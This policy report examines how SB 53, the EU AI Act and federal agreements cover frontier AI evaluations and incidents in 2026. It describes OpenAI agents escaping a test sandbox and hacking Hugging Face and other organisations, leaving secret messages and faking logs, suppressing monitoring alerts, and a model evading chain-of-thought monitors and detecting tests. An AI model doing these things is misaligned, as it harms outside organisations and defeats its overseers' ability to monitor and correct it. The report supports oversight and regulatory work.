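The framework required by SB 53 covers catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a foreseeable risk that a model will help cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful supervision, or a model escaping its developer's or user's control. The developer must describe how it handles ten subjects, including the levels of ability at which it would consider a model dangerous, the safeguards it would then apply,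 and its use of outside assessors. The law lets the developer choose those levels.

A transparency report must include basic facts about the model, such as its release date, intended uses and supported languages. A large developer must also summarize its risk assessments, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and anything else it did to follow its framework. It can put all this in a system card, the document developers commonly publish with a new model to describe their tests. The law does not require a developer to say how many times it ran a test.

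Developers also have some control over when they must produce a transparency report. The requirement covers new models and "substantially modified" versions of old ones, and each developer describes in its own framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial. California's self-driving car companies had similar freedom to decide what counted as a failure. A developer doesn't need to produce a transparency report for a model it uses only internally, because the duty begins when it makes the model available to others.

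SB 53 lets developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. The law does not require them to send that version to the state.

The confidential summaries cover what the public reports leave out. Developers submit them to the Office of Emergency Services through a secure portal linked from Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page. But developers must summarize "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, so the state learns only about the assessments they chose to carry out.

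The office may also do little with the internal-use summaries. SB 53 requires it to review reports of critical safety incidents, but not the summaries. The law lets the office share incident reports with the legislature, the governor and other agencies, but doesn't mention sharing the summaries. Only staff with a specific need to know may see them. The attorney general, the only official who can seek a penalty under SB 53, doesn't automatically receive them.

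Earlier versions of the bill were stricter. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the same set of amendments removed independent audits, which would have started in 2030, took the internal-use assessments out of the public reports, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million per violation to $1 million. For the smallest company that counts as a large developer, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. A developer is also not liable for a false statement about its risks if the statement was made in good faith and was reasonable at the time.

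### Europe and the other states

The EU's AI Act places binding duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, backed by significant penalties. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, notes this in comparing the Act with the US approach. A voluntary Code of Practice describes how developers of the most capable models can meet those duties. Developers who follow it must send a Safety and Security Model Report to the European Commission's AI Office. Enforcement for these models began in August 2026, according to Tech Jack Solutions' guidance for compliance teams.

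OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is a single document written to satisfy both California and the EU. It says the Model Report records the results of OpenAI's risk assessments and safeguards, and it treats that report as equivalent to California's transparency report. A US company is responsible for complying in California, and an Irish subsidiary, whose board oversees these risks, is responsible in Europe.

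One clear advantage of the European report is that it can change after release. California requires another transparency report only when the developer releases a new or substantially modified model. OpenAI commits to updating its European report if it has reason to believe that its grounds for considering a model safe enough no longer hold, for example after a serious incident. It also decides every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating.

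OpenAI won't consider an update necessary if the model's abilities haven't materially changed, if it is considered similarly safe or safer, or if OpenAI plans to release a more capable model in less than a month. The last exception saves the company from revising a report it is about to replace. But customers may keep using the older model, and a developer that releases models every month or two could rely on this exception often.

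By October 2026, New York and Illinois had also enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three states by AEI, a conservative think tank. AEI considers mandatory transparency the right place to start because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

### Federal testing depends on consent

The federal government has access to some AI models themselves, which SB 53 does not give California. In May 2026, the Commerce Department announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let its Center for AI Standards and Innovation test their models before release. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* reports that the testing takes place in classified environments and includes versions with some or all safeguards removed. Testing without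 safeguards matters because a model that refuses to help with a cyberattack may still be able to carry one out, and a user might find a way around the refusal.

The companies entered these agreements voluntarily, and developers would also choose whether to join the program that President Trump ordered on June 2, 2026. His executive order gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency would use the test to decide which models are "covered frontier models." California instead defines frontier models by the computing power used to train them.

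A developer with a covered model may give the government access for up to 30 days before a wider release. The developer would then give limited access to "trusted partners" chosen with the government's help. The order expressly rules out a mandatory license or approval. Levi and colleagues note that the order sets no penalty for staying out, though they think a company that stayed out might be at a disadvantage for government contracts.

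| Source of information | What officials get | When | Can the developer decline? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California transparency report | The summary that everyone else can read | By the day of release | No |
| California internal-use summary | A confidential summary of the developer's own assessments | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets | No |
| EU Model Report | Results of the developer's risk assessments and safeguards | For each covered model, with later updates | The Code is voluntary, but the AI Act's duties are binding |
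| Commerce Department agreements | The model itself, sometimes without safeguards | Before release | Yes |
| June 2026 executive order | The model itself | Up to 30 days before wider release | Yes |

American officials therefore have a legal right to written summaries, but they can get access to the models only with the developer's permission. SB 53 gives California no power to test models itself or to refuse to approve them, and regulators needed both powers in the Volkswagen case.

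Federal policy does not appear to have moved toward mandatory testing since June. In late September, AI executives met President Trump and endorsed an approach that favors self-regulation over government oversight, according to *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale. Two new California laws, AB 1405 and SB 813, by contrast, create a state-recognized system for auditing AI, including independent verification organizations. WilmerHale expects that outside assessments may become a more important part of compliance.

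### What one system card reveals about a dangerous ability

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in stages, starting on September 3, 2026. It was the company's first model to cross its "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, so OpenAI initially limited it to businesses, giving them time to fix vulnerabilities, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). OpenAI's conclusion about hacking and its response are clear, but its findings about the model's ability to evade monitoring are harder to interpret.

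OpenAI monitors its models partly by reading their chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it answers or acts. The monitor may miss a rule violation if the model's reasoning doesn't reveal it. In a safety overview of Astra, OpenAI disclosed that models of this class could evade its monitors "under adversarial conditions." This finding came mainly from tests in which OpenAI had instructed the model to evade monitoring. OpenAI found no sign of the model hiding reasoning inside ordinary text, which suggested that the risk might be largely limited to tasks that need less reasoning.

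This candidly discloses an uncomfortable result, and an official could learn a lot from it. To judge how serious the danger is, the official would also want to know how often the model succeeded, how hard OpenAI tried to bring out the ability, what result would have counted as dangerous, and whether anyone outside the company checked.

A developer could truthfully say that a model "could evade" monitors whether it succeeded once in 1,000 attempts or 500 times. Those results call for very different responses, and SB 53 does not require the developer to disclose which it found. The number of attempts matters just as much when the developer observes no evasion. If a model evades its monitor 3% of the time, there is about a 5% chance that it never succeeds in 100 attempts, and the developer could accurately report that it had observed no evasion. If customers then gave the model 10,000 similar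 tasks, it would evade the monitor about 300 times.

One way OpenAI tried to draw out the ability was to instruct Astra to evade monitoring. This makes the test a better measure of what Astra can do, but a worse measure of what it would do unprompted. On unprompted behavior, OpenAI said its alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as intended, found Astra less likely overall than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to violate security and safety restrictions. Regulators need both findings because a model that rarely misbehaves may still be hard to catch when it does.

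OpenAI's framework treats the result of a one-time attempt to bring out a model's abilities as a lower bound, since better techniques or tools may reveal more later. A regulator comparing two developers would therefore need to know how much effort each had put into testing. Otherwise, the company that tried harder could appear to have built the more dangerous model, much as Bosch's difficult road tests raised its disengagement count.

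The framework also supplies a threshold. It sorts the risk of losing control of a model into three tiers:

- A tier 1 model can deceive in narrow situations when heavily prompted.
- A tier 2 model can "reliably evade detection" across a variety of tests, including by evading chain-of-thought monitoring, and does complex work about as well as a human expert.
- A tier 3 model surpasses the best experts at most complex projects, and monitoring cannot reliably detect or rule out evasion.

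OpenAI's description of Astra could fit tier 1 or tier 2. The model evaded monitors, as in tier 2, but mainly when told to, as in tier 1. Which tier applies depends largely on what "reliably" means and how often the model succeeded. OpenAI did not publish a tier for Astra, so an official would have to guess.

SB 53 requires a developer to disclose "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved," but not whether those evaluators had enough time and access or agreed with the developer's conclusions. OpenAI's framework says the company "may" consult outside experts, which leaves the decision to OpenAI.

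Astra's ability to recognize a test creates a further problem. OpenAI revised the alignment section of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on September 9, six days after publication, according to the card's change log. The company added that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. It also advised readers to consider the results alongside its findings on evaluation awareness, the model's recognition that it is being tested.

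In the same revision, OpenAI clarified which tests it had built after training the model. This affects how much weight the results deserve, because a model may do well on a test that resembles its training without behaving well elsewhere. OpenAI also explained how a "honeypot" test, which gives a model an opportunity to misbehave, related to the model's training and to a real incident in July. People who read the card on release day did not have these explanations. The public change log does show readers that the card changed and why. Volkswagen's regulators never had such a record of the software updates to its cars.

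### The Midas Project's allegation

The missing tiers are central to a complaint from the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies. In September 2026, it alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times that year by not publishing risk assessments that OpenAI's framework called for. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had not assigned risk tiers to any major model released since it published the framework in May. Those releases were a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 in July and Astra in September. Midas founder Tyler Johnston said companies can choose their own rules but then have to follow them.

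OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident" it complied with the law and that it shares its findings through system cards and safety frameworks. It had published assessments of these models under an older internal policy, the Preparedness Framework, which it called "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. It said the newer framework explains how its existing practices meet legal requirements. Midas objected that the older policy does not include an assessment of loss of control.

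Part of the complaint goes beyond what OpenAI committed to in its framework. According to Forlini, OpenAI committed to assigning each model a tier in four categories of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. But OpenAI set no tiers for manipulation, because it was still developing a way to assess that risk. For the other three categories, it promised to use tiers "where appropriate and practicable." It also described most of its loss-of-control tiers as exploratory, and in the section on reporting it doesn't promise to publish a tier for any model.

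The law may still have required OpenAI to publish more, because a large developer must summarize in its transparency report the assessments it carried out under its framework and their results. OpenAI says in its framework that it "currently" estimates the likelihood and severity of harm from loss of control. If it made that estimate for Astra, it had to publish a summary. If it didn't, it may have failed to follow its framework, which is a separate violation.

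OpenAI's best defense is probably that it published this information under a different name. Astra's system card has an alignment section, and SB 53 allows a developer to put its summaries in a system card without requiring the headings to match the framework. This defense is strongest for cyberattacks, because OpenAI publicly rated Astra "critical," and Forlini's description of that rating closely resembles tier 3 in the new framework. It is weaker for loss of control, where a reader could find relevant tests but not OpenAI's conclusion about how much risk remained or why it was acceptable.

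The Midas Project had made a similar complaint in February about GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Its *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* says this was the first model that OpenAI rated "high" for cybersecurity, and that under the Preparedness Framework this rating should have triggered safeguards to keep the model from acting against its developer's intentions. OpenAI replied that Midas had misread the policy, but also called the wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intent in the safety report released with the model (Fortune, 2026). A developer that explains an ambiguous promise only when it releases the model can choose the reading that permits the release. OpenAI may have intended that reading all along, but an outsider can't verify this.

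Midas could make both complaints only because OpenAI had published its policies and its test reports. COMPare could check clinical trials for the same reason, but a trial's registered outcomes are more specific than OpenAI's framework. Phrases such as "where appropriate" leave an AI developer more ways to argue that it kept its commitments.

California does not appear to have announced a finding on either complaint. If the attorney general brought a case and a court counted each of the three releases as one violation, the penalties could reach $3 million.

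### Has any public decision followed from the reports?

SB 53 took effect in January 2026, so these reports have had less than a year to influence anyone. No public decision by a state, federal or European authority appears to be based on a transparency report, an internal-use summary or a Model Report.

The closest candidate is California's lawsuit against OpenAI, which Attorney General Rob Bonta filed on November 16, after the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked another company. Bonta opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena in late September, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). His office also said it was monitoring whether the AI industry was complying with California law.

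The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and did not follow its own internal policies. No court has ruled on these claims. The complaint's caption cites the state's unfair-competition and nuisance laws, not SB 53. An SB 53 violation could still become relevant, because the unfair-competition law covers business practices that violate other laws.

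The complaint also suggests that the attorney general had trouble getting information that a regulator might expect to have already. It says that OpenAI recently admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and it accuses the company of answering subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI's confidential summaries to the Office of Emergency Services may have mentioned the losses of control, but SB 53 did not clearly instruct the office to tell the attorney general.

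Governor Newsom signed an executive order on September 18 to examine whether the law needs strengthening. It called for recommendations by November 16 on subjects including onsite audits and independent verification of developers' safety documents, according to EconoTimes' *California Agency Considers Court Action Against Companies That Violate State Rules*. The order could lead to better reports, but the article doesn't link it to anything officials had learned from existing reports.

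Officials may have used the confidential summaries in ways the public can't see, for example by asking a developer about a worrying result. Ziosi and colleagues wrote in November that California was still making basic choices about the law, including how detailed the frameworks should be. The Office of Emergency Services must publish annual reports from January 2027, but SB 53 only requires them to cover critical safety incidents, so the office could comply without revealing whether anyone had read the internal-use summaries.

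## Did disclosure law cover the AI test failures of 2026?

In July 2026, OpenAI models under internal evaluation left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. California's Office of Emergency Services says SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the attack. That position is defensible, but it depends on a disputed clause, and the office took it before some of the most relevant facts were public. The case that European law required a report is stronger, and OpenAI did notify the EU's AI Office. Most of what the public knows about this attack and others like it came from sources other than mandatory disclosures.

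### Who knew and who was told

Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to disclose the intrusion publicly. It had detected and stopped the attack on its own, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. OpenAI says it realized it had lost control of its models only after Hugging Face told it about the attack, according to the California Department of Justice's complaint. The state alleges that OpenAI had ignored or missed warning signs for weeks.

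| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| May | OpenAI detected irregular activity in its testing | OpenAI |
| Before July 16 | Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion | Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had breached its systems | The public |
| July 21 | OpenAI announced that its models were responsible | The public |
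| August 10 | A state official told lawmakers that the attack was not reportable | The legislature |
| August 26 | OpenAI and outside investigators published detailed reports | The public |

OpenAI also told Bloomberg that it had been in contact with law enforcement and other government authorities. If SB 53 had covered the attack, its 15-day reporting deadline would have passed by August 5, five days before the hearing.

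### SB 53's definition, part by part

The California Legislature listed four kinds of critical safety incident, each with its own conditions.

| Kind of incident | Condition | The July attack |
|---|---|---|
| Someone accesses, alters or takes a model's weights without authorization | Death or bodily injury results | No reported injury |
| A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm | The risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | The conduct fits, but the harm was far smaller |
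| A developer loses control of a model | Death or bodily injury results | Loss of control, but no reported injury |
| A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring | It happens outside certain evaluations and demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Disputed |

Because the other clauses require injury or enormous damage, only the deception clause could apply. That requirement also limits what the state can learn, because a government would hardly need a confidential report to find out about an AI attack that killed 50 people. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) argue that companies should have to report losses of control and stolen models even if nobody has been hurt.

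The deception clause applies only "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior," where "this behavior" means deceiving the developer to get around its controls. That exclusion is narrower than KQED suggested when it reported that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The exclusion clearly applied when OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors. In July, however, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, and Arnold and Llerena think the exclusion arguably does not cover an unplanned attack on a real company. OpenAI could reply that a hacking test invites a model to defeat security measures, but it wanted the models to defeat the measures in the test, not its own.

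In July, it was unclear whether the models had deceived OpenAI. Arnold and Llerena wrote then that the agents might simply have used every available means to solve the task, and that public accounts did not show whether they had tried to hide their efforts. The late August report by METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research groups, provided better evidence. According to Mission Local, the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their own activity logs, which is a clear way to deceive anyone monitoring them.

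The remaining requirement is that the deception demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk," which Arnold and Llerena consider the hardest to meet. The attack injured nobody and did limited financial damage, far short of the mass casualties or billion-dollar losses in the law. But the law's definition of catastrophic risk specifically mentions unsupervised cyberattacks and models that evade their developer's control. Hundreds of agents did both at once, and OpenAI didn't notice until the victim told it. An attack that does little damage can still show that a far worse one is more likely than people thought. The law doesn't define how large an increase is "material" or what to measure it against, so a careful lawyer could have advised OpenAI either way.

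Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the emergency office, told the August 10 hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold." In the quoted remark, he did not specify which condition it failed. He spoke 16 days before METR and Redwood published their findings, and the office does not appear to have revisited the question in light of the faked logs. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53."

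The definition is hard to apply by the reporting deadline. A company must decide within 15 days whether a model deceived it and whether the risk of catastrophe has increased, but finding out may take a long investigation. Arnold and Llerena point out that incident reports are supposed to produce this information, so it makes little sense to require companies to have it before they report.

The state might have learned little even from a mandatory report. The law requires the reporting form to cover the date of an incident, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The form does not have to cover how long the company took to notice the incident or whether there had been earlier warnings.

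A later discovery may fit the deception clause better. According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI reported in early October that agents it was using internally were able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If this happened during ordinary work, the exclusion for evaluations would not apply, but the other conditions would still have to be met. Incident reports are confidential, so the public can't tell whether OpenAI filed one.

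New York's and Illinois's laws won't close these gaps. They take effect at the beginning of 2027 and shorten the reporting deadline to 72 hours, but *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) explains that they define a critical safety incident in essentially the same way.

### The European duty is broader but uncertain

Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay," along with possible corrective measures, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) sets out the definition. A serious incident is one in which an AI system's malfunction leads, directly or indirectly, to any of the following:

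- a person's death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The European threshold is lower than California's in several respects. Serious property damage can meet it without reaching $1 billion, and the definition has no exception for evaluations.

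In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026), Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch conclude that the July attack was reportable in the EU but that future incidents may not be. Fischer and Presta cite the same article for nearly the opposite point, that the Act's definition of a serious incident arguably did not cover the attack because it caused none of the listed harms. The European Commission's guidance supports Bastians and Herbosch's conclusion by counting cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but it is not binding. A breach that exposed personal data might also infringe EU data protection law and so count as a listed harm to fundamental rights. In July, however, it was still unclear whether the models had taken data belonging to Hugging Face's customers or partners.

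OpenAI notified the AI Office anyway. Neither OpenAI nor the office appears to have published the notice, so outsiders can't compare it with what OpenAI told the public. By mid-October, the office had judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. This comes closer to meeting the test for informing oversight than any AI disclosure in California has, because officials reviewed a company's report and acted on its shortcomings. But OpenAI had announced the attack publicly, so the office would have known about it without the notice.

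Bastians and Herbosch's warning about future incidents is plausible partly because the law is vague about how serious harm must be before a company has to report it. In September, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report about another security incident, known as RubyGems after a software package repository, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but Euractiv notes that the law isn't entirely clear about when companies must report.

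The other reason is that many models misbehave before their release. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, explains that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. On that reading, a developer might have no obligations to the EU over an attack by a model it had never offered to anyone. Andrš disagrees, arguing in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (2026) that the Act may still cover models that stay in-house. The July attack involved both an unreleased model and GPT-5.6 Sol, from a generation OpenAI had begun previewing in June. An attack by unreleased models alone would test this question more directly.

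The Commission can also get information without relying on the definition. In August, it confirmed that it had sent formal requests about systemic risk to leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. By November, it was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

### How the other incidents came out

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* observes that outside researchers, government evaluators, companies that had been attacked and the AI developers themselves brought the recent incidents to public attention. None of the incidents first became public through a mandatory report. Similarly, California's disengagement reports never captured the stalled robotaxis.

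Late in July, KQED noted that only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed models escaping containment, and that other developers' silence didn't mean they had no such cases. Meta and Google did have cases, which came out later. The disclosures varied a great deal in speed and quality:

- Anthropic announced in July that its Claude models had broken out of test environments and entered three outside organizations' systems, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. It later published a detailed assessment.
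- Google waited nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside lab's test. It did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.
- OpenAI discovered that an agent had breached an Australian portal for Medicare statistics, waited a month, and then emailed a general government inbox. It has since apologized for not sharing its preliminary findings sooner.
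- Reuters reported in September that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German website in May, an incident the company had not disclosed.

Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that by September 30, OpenAI had notified 100 outside organizations about what it called misaligned activity by its models. The affected organizations learned what had happened from these notices, but no regulator got a complete list from them.

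California already requires hacked companies to disclose data breaches. So if an AI model steals personal data from a company, that company may have to tell the public, while the company that was running the model may have no duty to tell anyone.

The inquiry by METR and Redwood Research went further than a company announcement, but OpenAI limited its scope. The investigators studied only the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, although OpenAI acknowledged that it had detected irregular activity in May. At OpenAI's request, they also agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked, the extent of its security failures, or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. Their report is therefore good evidence of what the agents did in those weeks, but not of how OpenAI responded.

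OpenAI later fired three safety employees for allegedly sharing confidential information with independent evaluators, Duball reports. One of them had been the company's point of contact with METR and Redwood. OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information outside its procedures, but there isn't enough public evidence to judge that claim. SB 53 protects certain employees who report serious dangers to the attorney general, federal authorities or responsible people inside the company. It doesn't cover reports to outside evaluators, so an employee who shares confidential information with them can't rely on that protection.

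### The investigations

Attorney General Rob Bonta's lawsuit against OpenAI is pending in San Francisco Superior Court. Bonta wants a judge to declare OpenAI's practices a public nuisance, order the company to change them, and make it give up any profits from them. He says in the complaint that OpenAI and others have since identified similar attacks by the company's agents, including one in which experimental agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI.

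The state also accuses OpenAI of withholding details of "the full universe of incidents known to the company" (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to address the problem and would continue to engage constructively with Bonta's office. He also said the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified.

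Other authorities are also using compulsion. In August, the Alabama Attorney General (2026) subpoenaed OpenAI after joining other states in a letter demanding transparency from the company. Duball also mentions reports that a US Federal Trade Commission inquiry into OpenAI and other developers was likely to escalate.

Officials can subpoena information that no disclosure law covers, but they have to know there is something to ask about, and a subpoena comes after the harm. If investigators mainly pursue the companies that come forward, others may stay quiet. Arnold and Llerena warn that under voluntary reporting, more open companies face greater scrutiny than less cooperative ones. OpenAI is an imperfect example, because Hugging Face had already announced the attack and might have traced it to OpenAI anyway.

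### Should California change the law?

OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53, but on August 21 it asked California to strengthen the law. The company wants the law to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for "potential serious incidents." It defines these as conduct that could bypass another organization's security controls and compromise its confidential information. It also wants stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout a model's development.

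Companies can't report attacks they haven't noticed, a problem that the monitoring proposal addresses and a broader definition alone would not. OpenAI, for example, says it learned from Hugging Face that it had lost control of its models. Consumer Reports made a similar point about carmakers that don't collect crash data.

The part of OpenAI's proposal that Engadget quotes would require companies to monitor for incidents but includes no requirement to report them. It is also narrower than the standard OpenAI used for its own notices, which covered cases where a model bypassed security controls or might have made an online service unavailable. For example, an agent that took a hospital's website offline without accessing confidential information would meet the notice standard but not the proposed legal one.

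Some people also question OpenAI's motives. Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control systems company, said the new requirements could create a "moat" because smaller developers would struggle to afford them, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). He added that the protections might still be necessary. The effect on competition would depend on who had to comply. SB 53's incident-reporting duty covers every frontier developer, but the state can fine only large ones, and legislators could also limit a monitoring duty to large developers.

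Senator Scott Wiener favors independent audits as the remedy. In July, he told KQED that he still considered SB 53 a strong law, but by September he regretted losing SB 1047, which would have required annual audits. With a legal right of access, an auditor visiting in June might have asked about the irregular activity in May, but an audit that ended in April would have missed it.

The emergency office defends the existing threshold. Its spokesperson told Mission Local that the law is not meant to cover "every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company." This concern is reasonable, because AI companies deal with phishing emails and stolen laptops like everyone else, and too many trivial reports could make the important ones harder to notice. But legislators could require companies to report when a model breaks into someone else's systems without making them report every minor incident.

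The number of reports also looks manageable. OpenAI sent notices to 100 organizations, and some may have concerned the same incident. By comparison, NHTSA expects thousands of crash reports a year. California would need staff who could understand the AI reports, but probably not many.

Arnold and Llerena suggest ways to limit the burden of reporting. A company dealing with an emergency could send a brief notice and provide the details after controlling the problem, while less urgent incidents could go into periodic reports. They also want regulators to be able to adjust the definition as they learn which events matter, and to investigate when a report leaves important questions unanswered.

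Governor Newsom's office responded to SB 53's critics by saying that the law "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs." The annual review it provides for is narrower than that. The Department of Technology must consider whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, but not the definition of a critical safety incident. The emergency office can accept compliance with an equivalent or stricter federal standard, but SB 53 does not expressly let it broaden California's definition of an incident, so that would take a new law.

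OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, xAI and Nvidia have signed a nonbinding White House accord in which they commit to controls and audits. OpenAI's Chris Lehane has said the companies still need to make the commitments more specific.

No California legislator appears to have introduced a bill to amend SB 53's incident definition. OpenAI made its proposal ten days before the state's August 31 deadline for passing bills, and the next legislative session begins on December 7.

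## Which lessons carry over to reports of AI evaluations?

Legislators who revisit SB 53 could borrow several ideas from older disclosure rules. They could define failures precisely, ask how much testing produced them, make developers commit to a plan in advance, send in outside testers, and treat candid companies more leniently. Each idea suits cars or drugs because of how companies test those products, but AI evaluations don't always work the same way.

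### What counts as a failure

Apple changed its reported disengagement rate by a factor of thousands when it started counting only "important" disengagements. A fixed definition could have prevented this if Apple recorded the events and two people reading the same record would classify it the same way. Recording is usually easier in AI because an agent's commands leave a log, although OpenAI's agents faked some of their logs in July. Agreeing on what counts as a failure is harder because it can depend on what the developer told the model.

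The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, put GPT-6 Astra through simulated hacking exercises in which someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. According to OpenAI's system card, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the rules didn't specify whether the internet was off limits, and in 2 of 500 when they prohibited internet access more explicitly. A developer that counted only breaches of explicit instructions could leave out all 60 runs in the first group. A regulator should count attacks on outsiders either way, because users won't list every company that a model must not hack.

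METR (2026) grades incidents partly by how far an agent knowingly went beyond what the user allowed, for example by breaking out of its test environment, and partly by what it did to avoid detection. An incident can score highly without injuring anyone, whereas most of SB 53's definition requires injury or enormous damage. But companies could argue about what a model "knew." A legal definition would be easier to apply if it described an action, such as accessing a system without authorization.

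That definition would cover near misses during testing. NHTSA rejected near-miss reports for cars partly because of the burden on companies, but an AI developer that already monitors its agents' logs would have less extra work. Near misses can also be informative. After incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low." Such incidents could change a regulator's view of the danger too.

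Arnold and Llerena suggest that a light reporting duty could cover many kinds of event, with narrower definitions for more demanding disclosures. The definitions will also have to change as models do. OpenAI recently increased the number of categories of misaligned behavior it tracks from 6 to 11. This probably catches more problems, but the number found can now rise even if the model hasn't changed. To keep its counts comparable, a developer could classify one set of logs under both the old and new definitions and publish both results.

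### Five percent or forty percent?

Suppose an evaluation asks a model to break into a test server, and the model succeeds in 5% of independent attempts. A developer that gives it one attempt per task would report a success rate of 5%. Another developer might allow ten attempts and count the task as solved if any of them works. The chance that all ten fail is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so this developer would report about 40% for the same model.

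The calculation assumes that the model has the same 5% chance on every attempt at every task. It might instead solve 5% of the tasks every time and the rest never, in which case more attempts would not help. Both models would score 5% on the first attempt:

| Attempts allowed per task | 5% chance on every attempt | Always solves 5% of tasks, never the others |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 23% | 5% |
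| 10 | 40% | 5% |
| 50 | 92% | 5% |
| 100 | 99% | 5% |

A report therefore needs to include the number of attempts and, ideally, the results for each task. Regulators could ask for both the first-attempt success rate and the rate after several attempts. Which rate matters more depends on how long each attempt takes and how much an attacker learns from it. A hacker may be able to try ten times in an afternoon and see at once which attempt worked. Someone following a model's instructions for growing a pathogen might spend weeks on each attempt without learning which step was wrong.

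The same arithmetic applies to safeguards. OpenAI reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of attempts at indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page. If the attempts were independent, an attacker who made 100 would have about a 19% chance of getting through at least once. For another kind of attack, OpenAI already counts the model as successful only if it withstands every attempt the attacker makes.

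Counts without denominators can be misleading. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that Astra falsified data 17 times in 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so 36 times in 100 runs. Sol's count was only about twice as high as Astra's, but its rate was more than 200 times as high.

The lesson about denominators carries over well, but an AI report needs several of them. Miles driven provide a rough common denominator for cars. AI evaluations have no single equivalent, because results also depend on computing budget and on how hard testers try to draw out a model's abilities. AISI includes some of this context when it reports on hacking. In February 2026, it estimated how quickly models were progressing to longer hacking tasks, and specified that they had to succeed 80% of the time and could use up to 2.5 million tokens, the units of text that models process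 (Help Net Security, *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*).

### What published reports leave out

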